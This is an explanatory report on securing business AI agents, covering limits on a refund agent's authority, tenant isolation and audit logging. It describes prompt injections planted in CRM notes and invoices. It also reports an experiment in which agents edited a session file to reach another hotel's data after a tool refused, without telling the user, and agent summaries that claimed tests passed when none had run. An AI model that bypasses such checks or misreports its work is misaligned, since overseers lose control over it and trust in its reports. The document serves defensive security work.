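A dishonest customer could still claim she declined an installation that she wanted. The clerk must judge that claim much as clerks did before Pellworth had an agent. The most the customer can gain is a refund of her own money, within the limits set in the payment software.

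### How much of the agent's value is lost?

Critics can fairly object that these limits remove much of what a company pays for. Code now determines the steps in Pellworth's refund process, so by Anthropic's definition it is a workflow and no longer an agent. Meta acknowledges that its rule is a poor fit for some popular uses, such as background work that would be disrupted by stopping for a person. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools with less oversight.

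Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security while they depend on current language models. They recommend asking which useful agents a company can build safely now. Doshi and colleagues also favour agents built for one task, because developers can then state precisely what must never happen.

How much protection reduces task completion also depends heavily on the task. Yu and colleagues found that most of the reduction came from tasks in which the agent had to act on something it found by reading, such as an account number in a bill. Completion fell much less when the user named the target. In their banking tests under attack, the protected agent completed slightly more of its users' tasks than the unprotected one (67.4% compared with 64.9%) because blocked injections no longer diverted it.

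For refund disputes, the replies are convincing. Older software's main difficulty was understanding badly written complaints, and the rebuilt system still uses a model for that. Choosing the payee and the amount never required a model.

The objection is much stronger for an agent that finds new suppliers, negotiates with them and pays their invoices. To be useful, it must act on what strangers write, and none of these controls can reliably tell a supplier's real bank account from an attacker's. The agent can still search for suppliers and draft messages, but someone should confirm each new account through a separate channel before the first payment.

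## What keeps one customer's data out of another customer's agent?

The limits on Pellworth's own agent don't help if tenant isolation fails and the vendor's software gives Pellworth's invoices to another company.

### Asana's exposure in 2025

Jessica Lyons of The Register reports that Asana, a project management software company, launched its MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could search their Asana data from other companies' AI applications. On 4 June, Asana found a bug in the server that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the cause was not an outside attack.

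Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected. The exposed data could include tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, limited to what the MCP user could access.

Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. SANS's *NewsBites* reports that it also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. On its status page, Asana first described the work as maintenance. The messages collected in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* don't mention a bug until 16 June, 12 days after Asana found it. Until then, a customer relying on the status page would have had no reason to check what its users had seen.

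Asana didn't explain the coding error in its incident report, so outsiders can't tell which part of the system mixed the data. Asana has since replaced the server with a second version.

### Where tenants can mix

A hosted agent has at least six shared parts in which one tenant's data can reach another.

| Shared part | What the tenants share | How the data can mix |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Tables that hold every tenant's records | A query lacks the filter for the right tenant |
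| Document search | An index of every tenant's documents | The search returns the best match, whoever owns it |
| Conversation memory | A store of earlier messages and tool results | The agent loads the wrong conversation, or keeps material after the user's access has changed |
| Caches (copies kept to save time) | Recent results or open connections | The software reuses a copy it made for someone else |
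| Credentials | A store of keys, or one key for all tenants | The software picks the wrong key, or the model picks the wrong tenant |
| Logs | A store of messages, answers and tool results | A wrong setting sends one tenant's log to another |

The agent may use all six while handling a single email, so a vendor that explains only how it separates customers in its database has covered one of them.

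Leaks through conversation memory are easy to overlook because the original lookup may have been authorized. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper works for both Pellworth and a rival, and switches from Pellworth to the rival partway through a conversation with the agent. Pellworth's figures are still in the context window when the agent starts writing to the rival's records. To prevent this, the software has to start a new conversation when the bookkeeper switches companies, or check permissions again at every turn.

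### Leaks between strangers and over-reach

A leak between strangers occurs when someone receives data that their credential doesn't permit them to see, such as when a rival supplier opens Pellworth's invoices. An agent over-reaches when its credential permits the access but its task doesn't require it. Pellworth's accounting credential opens every invoice, so Pellworth's agent would be over-reaching if it read a hotel's invoices while settling the café's dispute.

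A vendor can prevent leaks between unrelated customers by checking each request against the credential behind it. This check can't stop an agent from accessing more data than its task needs when the credential is valid for that data. Preventing that requires a narrower credential or a separate limit for each task.

Two reports about Rovo, the AI assistant from the software company Atlassian, show why this distinction matters. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker obtain a private key from a victim's internal documents after one click. The attacker could get only data that the signed-in victim was allowed to open, and Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July. In September, OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) reported a far more serious claim, that a researcher had reached other customers' Rovo sessions and run code in them. But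 OffSeq's page is a machine-written summary of the researcher's own Reddit post, so buyers should treat the claim as unconfirmed.

The distinction disappears if a vendor uses one powerful credential for all its customers. That credential gives access to the data of several hundred companies, so any over-reach by Pellworth's agent could leak data between customers. Pellworth should therefore ask which credential each tool uses and what else that credential can access.

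### Relevant and permitted

Many agents search a collection of documents before they answer. The search software scores each document by how closely its words, its meaning or both match the question, and returns the best matches. The score doesn't depend on which customer owns the document. If the vendor keeps all its customers' refund policies in one index, a question about a faulty oven will match the policy of any company that sells ovens.

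Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state the condition for a secure search. For a query q from a user u, the software may return a document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit.

Here θ is the lowest acceptable relevance score, and P is the rule that decides whether this user may see this document. The relevance test and the permission rule are independent, so better ranking does not improve security. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything it receives, so the software has to apply the rule before any text enters the context window.

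One experiment tested permission checks using three artificial tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, with 100 documents each on partly overlapping topics. It ran 300 cross-tenant probes in each of four configurations. In a typical probe, a finance user asked for engineering documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of probes returned another tenant's data, but none did with the checks.

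The researchers also tried 90 prompt injections per configuration. Without permission checks, 62% to 80% of the injections retrieved another tenant's data, a lower rate than for ordinary questions. Users of an unprotected search don't need an injection to see another tenant's documents and may see them by accident. With the checks on, every injection failed because the search never returned the documents the attacker wanted.

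The design nearly guarantees these results. Nothing stops a search without a permission rule from returning other tenants' documents, and a correct rule blocks them all, so the 0% mainly shows that the rule worked as intended in the tested software. The test used a simple stand-in for the login system to identify each user's tenant, so it couldn't reveal mistakes in that step. Arceo and Narsing both work at Red Hat AI and tested their own implementation, in an open-source framework called OGX.

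The latency measurements are more informative. Permission checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent contacting the server that verifies the user. The model took three to seven seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

The order of the steps matters much more. Some databases can apply the permission rule only after the search has picked its best matches. This is secure, but most of those matches may be other tenants' documents. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect on recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds, while fetching five times as many results as they needed.

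| Passages in the shared index | Recall when filtering after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

Suppose Pellworth's vendor serves 400 similar companies that store equally relevant documents, and the software fetches the 25 best matches before filtering out other companies' documents. Each match would have a 1 in 400 chance of being Pellworth's, so only about one search in sixteen would return anything. When a search returns nothing, the agent might tell the café owner that Pellworth has no refund policy. No data would have leaked, and Pellworth would probably blame the model for the mistake.

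Databases that apply the rule during the search avoid this problem, and Arceo and Narsing report full recall for them at every size. In a separate benchmark, giving each tenant its own index also preserved full recall.

It also matters whose computer runs the permission checks. In two of the four configurations, software on the customer's side ran the agent's loop. The checks worked equally well there, but only because that software called the protected search. A dishonest customer could change its copy to call an unprotected search, if the vendor offers one. When the checks run on the vendor's server, the customer can still choose the question but can't change how the search runs.

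### Why checking the model's tenant number isn't enough

In most multi-tenant software, the program making a request names a tenant, and the service confirms that the program's credential covers that tenant. This works well for ordinary programs, because an attacker who wants another tenant's data has to change the code or steal a credential. With an agent, the model writes the tenant number, so injected text can change that number.

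Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, argue that the check then protects much less than it seems to. They define a stochastic deputy as a variant of the confused deputy that meets three conditions:

- It holds authority over more than the current request needs, and chooses which part to use.
- Its choice carries no guarantee of correctness, so the same input may lead to different choices.
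- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel.

A single successful prompt injection can reach every record of every tenant that the user's credential covers, whichever tenant the user was working on. This makes no difference for a user with one tenant, but for an accountant with forty client companies, a hostile invoice sent to one client could expose the data of the other thirty-nine. The service's access checks would not prevent this even if they worked correctly, because the accountant's credential is valid for all forty companies.

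The researchers tested this with booking data from a commercial hotel-management system. The user's credential covered three hotels, and the agent was working on one of them. They compared three versions of the lookup tool in 373 trials, using eight model configurations. In 130 trials, the user made a plausible business request for another hotel's figures to use in a comparison. Another 240 trials contained blatant injections, and three were harmless controls.

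| Version of the tool | Trials with the business request | Agent tried to read the other hotel's data | Other hotel's data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supplies a hotel number, and software checks it against the credential | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| The tool has no hotel number, and software sets the hotel for the session | 56 | At least 24 | 12, none through the tool |
| As in the first version, with an instruction never to open another hotel's data | 33 | 0 | 0 |

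In the first version, the tool fulfilled all 26 attempts. Three versions of GPT-5.6 made no attempt in 15 trials, while the other models tried in every trial. Claude Opus 5 tried every time, although it refused all 26 blatant injections with the same tool. It had little reason to treat the business request as an attack, since a real manager might well ask for such a comparison.

The models differed widely in how often they complied with the injections. With the first version of the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 27 of 36 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 18 of 36. GPT-5.6 complied in none of 30. If a vendor relies on the model's refusals to keep customers' data separate, switching models may weaken that protection even if no other code changes.

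The instruction in the third version also produced no leaks, but the researchers calculate that 33 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 10%. The second version gives a different kind of assurance because its tool didn't accept calls that named another hotel, and repeating the request wouldn't change that.

### What the hotel experiment leaves open

The user in these trials was entitled to data from all three hotels, so none of the 26 reads exposed data to a stranger. They were over-reach at most, and in the business-request trials the user had asked for the data herself. All 26 reads met Baig and colleagues' formal security goal, which requires only that an agent stay within the user's entitlement. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a check against the credential can't hold an agent to one tenant when the credential covers several.

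Removing the tenant number helps only if something else limits the session to one tenant. In the experiment, the software set one hotel for each session. The design Baig and colleagues propose for real use gives the agent all the access its credential allows, so a manager's agent could still reach every hotel in her portfolio. A company that wants tighter limits has to issue a credential for each session or task, but its managers can then no longer compare hotels in one conversation.

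The 12 leaks in the second version happened outside the tool. Some agents could also run commands on the test computer, where an editable file recorded which hotel the session was for. After the tool refused their requests, 12 agents switched the session to a different hotel, and none of them told the user. Eleven of these agents were Gemini and one was GPT-5.4 mini. Claude never did this, even in 15 trials designed to test whether being able to run commands made a difference.

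The hotel company's live system stores the entitlement in a digitally signed token, which an agent can't alter without invalidating it. The live server refused every request in seven tests with missing, expired or altered tokens. Those tests covered only refusals, but they support the researchers' view that removing the number and protecting the entitlement are both necessary. An agent that can run commands or edit files on its host needs particular care, because it may find a way around a well-designed tool.

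Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the hotel system. They report several results that count against their own design, including the 12 leaks, which makes the paper more credible. But the study covers only one system, and Pellworth's vendor may have built its tools quite differently.

### Cached connections and mixed sessions

Several flaws disclosed in 2026 did expose one user's data or access to strangers, and the model caused none of them. One affected the MCP server for Terraform, a program that companies use to set up and change their cloud systems. To save time, the server kept each user's connection open and looked it up by session number. IBM's *Security Bulletin* explains that in one mode the underlying MCP library didn't assign session numbers, so the server couldn't tell users apart and could carry out one person's tool calls with an earlier person's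 credential. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16498* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

In another mode the sessions did have numbers, but the server didn't check that a number belonged to the person using it. Anyone who obtained someone else's number could act with that person's credential, according to a second bulletin from IBM. Version 1.1.0 of the server fixed both flaws. The news site Forkast reports similar faults in the MCP server for Consul, a related product, and in the Python kit for building MCP software.

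The TypeScript kit had a related problem. PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK* reports that a server reusing one software object for several clients could send one client the results meant for another. The affected versions spanned about fifteen months, and the corrected kit stops with an error if a developer reuses the object this way. A fault in a kit can spread to many products whose buyers have never heard of the kit, so vendors need to know which versions they run.

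Microsoft's *MCP10*, a page of security guidance, describes a hypothetical case in which a server attaches one company's sales data to another company's session number. An employee of the second company later makes an unrelated request and receives the first company's customer names and prices. Software can prevent this by tying each session and cached connection to the verified user and checking that link on every request.

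### Logs, previews and a stranger at the door

Dify is an open-source platform on which companies build AI applications, and its makers also run a shared cloud version. In June 2026, Shani and Zaban (2026), in *DifyTap*, described four flaws in it, three of which could cross between tenants on the shared version:

- Anyone with a Dify account could change where another customer's application sent its activity log. The log contained users' messages and the model's answers, so an attacker could keep receiving them.
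- An account holder who knew a document's internal identifier could read its first 3,000 characters, whichever tenant had uploaded it.
- An outsider could send requests to an internal service that manages add-ons, including requests that named another tenant.

Anyone could open an account on the shared version, so the first flaw exposed every publicly accessible application. The third flaw has the highest severity score, 9.4 compared with 9.1 for the first, but Shani and Zaban found that in practice it gave access mainly to performance data. They considered it serious because any later change to the internal service could make it worse. Ranking these flaws by score alone would therefore misidentify the one that most threatened customers' conversations.

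None of the three required a prompt injection. Dify's software failed to check whether a request came from the right tenant, and the affected features are ones a buyer might not think to ask about. Shani and Zaban work for Zafran, which sells security products. They describe what attackers could have done but do not report any actual theft.

Fixing the flaws took more than six months from the first report in December 2025. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* named version 1.14.2 as the fix, but Shani and Zaban call that version only partly patched. Version 1.15.0 completed the fix on 25 June 2026, so companies that run their own copy of Dify and stopped at 1.14.2 still need to update.

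Microsoft had a similar failure in Azure SRE Agent, which helps companies keep their cloud systems running. The agent streamed all its activity through one connection point. According to a press report reproduced by longform.social, this point accepted login tokens from any organisation that used Microsoft's identity service, so someone at another company could have followed the agent's conversations. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and that it was not known to have been exploited.

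Sharing a running environment can also put customers' data at risk. One rogue agent could take over others on Google's platform because all agents in a project ran their custom code in the same place. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that an attacker could overwrite key files there, and that Google completed its fixes in June 2026. The risk applied only within a project, so the flaw did not allow leaks between Google's customers. It would have allowed leaks between a vendor's customers if the vendor ran their agents in a single project.

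### Database, application code or separate systems

Vendors can enforce isolation in the database, in their own application code, or by giving each customer a separate system. The choice matters most when a programmer makes a mistake.

| Where the vendor enforces isolation | If a programmer forgets the tenant filter | If code bypasses the usual path | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The database applies the filter anyway | The database refuses or returns nothing | Changes to a live database, and not every product has the feature built in |
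| One shared module of application code | The query fails with an error | The code can read every tenant's data | Every query must use the module |
| Separate system for each tenant | The query finds only that tenant's data | The code still finds only that tenant's data | Equipment and maintenance grow with the number of customers |

Many vendors use a weaker arrangement than any of these, in which each tool adds its own customer filter. If an agent has 40 tools that use 30 tables, programmers could forget the filter in up to 1,200 places. A missing filter causes no error, and the tool returns other customers' data as well.

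When the database enforces the separation, the application connects through an account that can see only the current tenant's rows. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this feature built in. MySQL doesn't, so Baig and colleagues designed a substitute and tested it on a local copy. Their live system still uses a shared module of application code, because changing the main database requires formal approval. They acknowledge that any code that bypasses this module can read every tenant's data.

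The database version gave stronger protection and was also faster in their tests. For a user with ten hotels, a typical query took about 1.1 seconds with the application module and 0.9 seconds with the database version. With twenty hotels, the times were 10.1 and 1.5 seconds. The researchers attributed the jump to 10.1 seconds to a missing index, which would have helped the database find the right rows faster, but they couldn't test this because they had only a read-only copy of the live data. Another company's timings could be quite different.

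When a query combines several tables, filtering only the main one can expose another customer's data. In the hotel system, a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst-affected link between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's records. A query that filtered only the bookings could have revealed names and phone numbers from those records. The researchers measured this risk without running such a query on the live system, and their software now filters every table in a query.

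Applications usually save time by keeping database connections open and reusing them, but a reused connection may still have the previous user's tenant attached, which can undo the protection. Baig and colleagues open a new connection for every request, which adds about 0.64 seconds each time. Part of that delay came from their own network, so it would probably be shorter on other systems. The team now thinks that reusing connections and resetting the tenant each time may be the better compromise, although an incorrect reset would silently show one tenant's data to another.

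The simplest guarantee is a separate system for each customer. When a company runs its own copy of Dify, the flaws that let data cross between tenants on the shared service can expose data only to people with access to that copy. But complete separation is expensive. With 400 customers and three models, it would require 1,200 model installations instead of three, and most of the 1,200 would be idle much of the time.

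Arceo and Narsing argue that vendors don't need a separate model for each customer, as long as permission checks control what enters each context window. This is reasonable for data the agent looks up, but permission checks don't cover what a model learned in training. If a vendor trains a shared model on its customers' records, the model could reveal one customer's data to another, and no search filter can prevent that.

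A vendor like Pellworth's could sensibly share one model among its customers, give each customer a separate search index and separate credentials, and have the database enforce filters. Pellworth can check part of this by testing with two accounts. Isolation between tenants doesn't restrict Pellworth's own agent, so Pellworth would still need the rebuilt refund process, which limits each case to one customer's account.

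## What should an agent platform log, and what can the logs prove?

When Pellworth's accountant asks, weeks later, why the café owner got £180 back, an investigator has to find out who asked for what, which version of the agent handled the case, what it read and who wrote that text. They also need to know which tools the agent called, what those tools returned, which rule allowed the refund, who approved it and what the payment service did. An audit log contains these facts only if software recorded each one at the time.

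### One refund in the log

The table shows a shortened log of the case under the rebuilt refund process, in which a clerk approves each refund.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Email 88140 from the café owner opens case 7731 for café account C-118 | Who asked, and for what? |
| 09:02:12 | Refund agent 4.2 starts, with the model's exact name and version 31 of its instructions | Which agent acted, and in what form? |
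| 09:02:14 | A model reads CRM note 552, which a salesperson pasted from an outside email on 3 March, and answers "unclear" | What text could have influenced the case, and who wrote it? |
| 09:02:15 | Invoice tool receives number 20418 and returns "installation, £180, paid by card" | What did the agent do, and what did it get back? |
| 09:02:16 | Rule 12 checks a proposed refund of £180 and sends it to a clerk | Why did the software allow, refuse or refer the action? |
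| 09:14:40 | Clerk 17 approves; the log keeps a copy of the screen | Who agreed, and to exactly what? |
| 09:14:41 | Payment service reports refund R-9056, £180, to the original card | What changed in the real world? |

Every entry would also carry the case number and Pellworth's tenant number, so that one search finds the whole case.

The payment service should supply the last entry, because the agent platform can record only that it requested a refund. The version numbers matter because the vendor may have changed the model or its instructions before anyone investigates. If the log omitted the origin of the CRM note, Pellworth's own salesperson would appear to have written text that came from a stranger.

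*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record much the same facts. It also recommends recording the model's reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, but this reasoning is harder to use as evidence.

### Missing fields

Most agent software already keeps some record of its steps so that engineers can find faults. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a record with everything an engineer needs can still lack information an investigator needs. It may show that the agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message or whether the message contained private data.

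Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five things an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove that if a policy that software can check depends on a field the log never records, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". Suppose Pellworth requires a clerk's approval for every refund, but the vendor's log has no field for approvals. Nobody could tell from the log whether the agent had obeyed the rule, even if it contained millions of entries.

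An agent platform should also log failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent fixed a real problem or found a way around the check.

### Why a deceived agent's entries look normal

Under Pellworth's original design, the hostile CRM note could have made the support agent email other customers' invoices to a stranger. The log would show the agent reading a note, looking up invoices and sending an email, all with valid credentials and permitted tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of a similar problem with impostors who use a trusted agent's identity. Detection software usually compares activity with a baseline of normal behaviour, so it may raise no alert until someone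 confirms that something is wrong.

An investigator could still catch the theft from the arguments and results of the tool calls, which show that the invoices belong to customers unrelated to the case and that the recipient's address isn't the café's. A log that lists only the names of the tools would look the same for the theft as for an honest reply.

Proving that the note caused the email is harder. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what evidence OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. They ran it on a test machine and compared the disk before and after each action. The session files held the most evidence, including messages, tool calls, results and some of the model's reasoning. But OpenClaw didn't save the context window as the model received it or explicitly log which tools were available at the time.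 The notes and settings used to build the context window could also have changed before an investigator arrived.

When the researchers repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file. An investigator who reruns Pellworth's case and gets a harmless result therefore can't conclude that the note was harmless. Storing the exact context window for each decision would at least show what text the model received, but not which sentence led to the decision.

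### Finding the responsible agent

Establishing the cause of an action is even harder when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that together wrongly approve a payment. One agent plans the work, another retrieves information and another acts, and each keeps its own partial log. The organisation may be unable to explain the payment or show that it followed its own rules. The agencies recommend a unified audit log of all exchanges between agents.

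*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which Zhang and others collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had experts mark what went wrong. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but the logs already recorded each failure, so more logging of the same kind might not have helped.

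Links between log entries seem to help a lot. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) tested whether an auditor could identify the faulty agent from the standard records of three protocols that agents use to communicate. The scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications, were 20%, 0% and 69%. They rose to 100%, 93.9% and 92.6% after the researchers added evidence linking each choice of agent, message and consequence across systems. The researchers tested their own method on their own benchmark, so the results may not carry over to other systems. The 0% is still informative because that protocol's records omitted the links needed to identify the responsible agent.

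### The agent's own account

Many agents end a task with a summary of what they did, and a busy manager may read nothing else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding-agent sessions. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. This figure alone isn't alarming, because summaries have to be short and the typical session had 59 actions.

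The unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained no test run. Another reported that it had requested to merge its changes, but its log showed only that it had looked at existing work. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. That sample contained only claims that simple software rules couldn't match to an action, so it overstates how often summaries are wrong. A model that judged the same 99 claims accepted 66, which is a reason not to rely on one model to verify another's summary.

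When agents departed from their plans, their summaries also tended to match the plan more closely than the work they had done. All the sessions involved programming, so a support agent may behave differently. Even so, Pellworth's accountant shouldn't accept "refund issued to original card" in a closing summary without a matching entry from the payment service.

The model's recorded reasoning calls for similar caution. It can help investigators decide where to look, for instance if the CRM note appears in it. But Gruber and Hilgert report that AI companies increasingly encrypt the full reasoning and show only a summary. Recorded reasoning also often omits what influenced a model's answer.

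### Actions outside the log

Agents do much of their work through tools, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary. If Pellworth connects an outside supplier's address checker, the vendor's log can show what the agent sent to the checker but not what the supplier did with the data. An investigator would also need the supplier's log, and a case number that appears in both logs to match their entries.

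When OpenClaw's main agent starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the user. An investigator who finds only that transcript might blame the user for the main agent's decision. OpenClaw also keeps a register of helpers, but depending on its settings, it may delete an entry as soon as the helper finishes or about an hour after creating the entry.

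### Who can change the log

An attacker who controls an agent may try to erase the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. Separate software records the agent's actions instead. If an agent asks to delete logs, that software should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. In the agencies' example of the malicious employee, such a review might have prevented the loss of the firewall logs.

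Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- **None.** Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Append-only.** The system accepts new entries but no deletions or reordering.
- **Hash-chained.** Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.
- **Signed.** A digital signature lets an outsider check the entries without trusting the system that produced them.

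A hash chain alone doesn't protect a log from someone with full control of it, who could alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how anchoring the records in a separate public log or ledger can remedy this. It also reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has named the integrity of audit trails as a gap and wants logs that agents can't tamper with. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against undetected changes.

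A signature shows that nobody has altered an entry since the software signed it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, had a problem with incomplete logs.

### Files that Copilot read without a record

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file without the expected entry in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the log normally recorded which file Copilot had accessed to write a summary, but omitted the file if the user also asked Copilot not to link to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without leaving the usual record.

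Korman reported the problem at once, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had begun to change. Microsoft told Korman on 2 August that a full fix was due on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but gave it no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, at first because customers didn't have to install anything and later because the flaw wasn't "critical". On 14 August Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

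Microsoft's fix seems to work, based on a single test. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that when Copilot was asked to summarise a document without linking to it, the log listed the files that Copilot had consulted.

Microsoft's reason for not issuing a number makes sense when a fix removes a flaw completely, but this fix couldn't restore the missing entries. Customers who use logs from before 18 August 2025 in an investigation or lawsuit therefore can't treat a missing entry as proof that nobody read a file. Korman wrote that any Copilot customer's log was probably wrong. That is plausible, since Korman found the gap by accident while testing a Pistachio product, but the article doesn't measure how often entries were missing.

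### Gaps reported in 2026

Microsoft's Copilot Studio had a similar problem. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025 the product didn't log certain changes to how companies shared agents, published them, set up their logins or configured their logging. Microsoft's documentation said some activities were logged when they produced no entries. During those weeks, someone could have weakened an agent's login settings without leaving a record in the log that administrators would check.

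Other gaps are deliberate or at least documented. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* describes a test in which Microsoft's log recorded administrative changes only for agents built in Copilot Studio. A company that also used other kinds of Copilot agents could easily assume the log covered them all.

In March 2026, Anthropic warned in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that activity in Cowork, one of its agent products, did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. It advised companies that need audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. In *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, it announced a beta that records prompts, responses, tool calls and the verified user. The beta left out some versions of Claude Code,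 Anthropic's programming agent, including sessions that run on other companies' clouds. *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* now lists Cowork sessions among the available data.

One vendor's products can therefore differ widely in what they log, and what they log can change within months. The documentation disclosed the limits on Cowork's logging but not the gap in Copilot Studio's, which a customer could have found only by making a change and checking whether it was logged.

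### A common format

A company that uses agents from several vendors also has to combine their logs, which is easier if the vendors use the same name for the same fact. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for the records that software produces as it runs. Its conventions for generative AI cover many of the facts in Pellworth's log. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the retrieved documents, and each tool call with its arguments and result. It has no specific field for a permission decision or a human approval, so vendors have to add their own.

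Software can support the format and still leave important details out of its logs. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents are optional, and software shouldn't record instructions, messages or answers unless someone turns this on. With the default settings, Pellworth's log might show that the agent called the email tool at 09:14 but not whom it wrote to. Engineers also often keep only a sample of such records to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but can't help settle a dispute about a refund that isn't in the sample.

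The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Vendors that support them may therefore support different versions.

### What detailed logs cost

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default for good reasons, including storage costs and privacy rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that long chains of reasoning and repeated context make logs very large, and that much of this text is of little use for oversight. They recommend storage-efficient methods that keep the critical information. For example, Pellworth could store an invoice once and refer to it in later log entries, instead of copying it for every model call that includes it.

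A complete log is also valuable to attackers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that it may contain the whole task, personal data and details from access tokens. The paper suggests encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by purpose and setting rules for how long to keep the data. The vendor also has to separate logs by tenant as strictly as the original records; one of the flaws in Dify exposed other customers' logs.

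Detailed logs can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened a file, even briefly during a search, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file.

A company can reduce these drawbacks by storing the content separately from the log. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems that handle sensitive data, because the company can then set separate access rules for the content. Pellworth's log would keep the times, tool names, decisions and a fingerprint of each text, while the texts would be in a more restricted store. Pellworth could delete an old email from that store without breaking the log's hash chain, but an investigator could then no longer read what the agent had read.

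Logs need to be kept long enough to cover slow attacks. Topedia reports that Microsoft keeps data on administrative changes to agents for up to 180 days, or 365 with a more expensive licence. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes an export that covers the past 180 days and contains identifiers for chats but not their titles or content. If a salesperson pasted a hostile note into the CRM in March and the agent first read it in October, a 180-day log would no longer show where the note came from.

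### Recording, alerting and stopping

Logging alone doesn't prevent harm. In a notice published after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and ways to interrupt or halt an agent. An alert helps only if someone can act on it in time. In the ShareLeak test, data still leaked despite a warning, and in another case a company's database was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to respond.

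Automatic stops are fast enough, but they also block legitimate work. Aegis is a policy check that allows each tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It signs a record of each decision, so the same step prevents harm and produces evidence. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which users wouldn't notice because a model takes seconds to answer.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that error rate, it would interrupt about 60 legitimate calls a day if Pellworth's agent made 5,000. The 48 attacks were a selected set, so the result can't show how Aegis would handle adaptive attacks. Even if they had been a random sample of real attacks, blocking all 48 would be compatible with missing up to 6% of real attacks.

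Pellworth could use automatic stops for a few clear signs of trouble, such as an email to an address that isn't on the customer's account or a sudden run of refunds. For less certain signs, such as an agent reading twice as many notes as usual, it could alert staff instead, because a mistaken alert would do less damage than a mistaken stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest comparing agents' own reports with independent logs. Pellworth's software could check every night that each refund in the payment service has a matching case and approval. Pellworth would then learn of a false refund the next morning instead of weeks later, when the accountant asked about it, though the check wouldn't prevent the refund.

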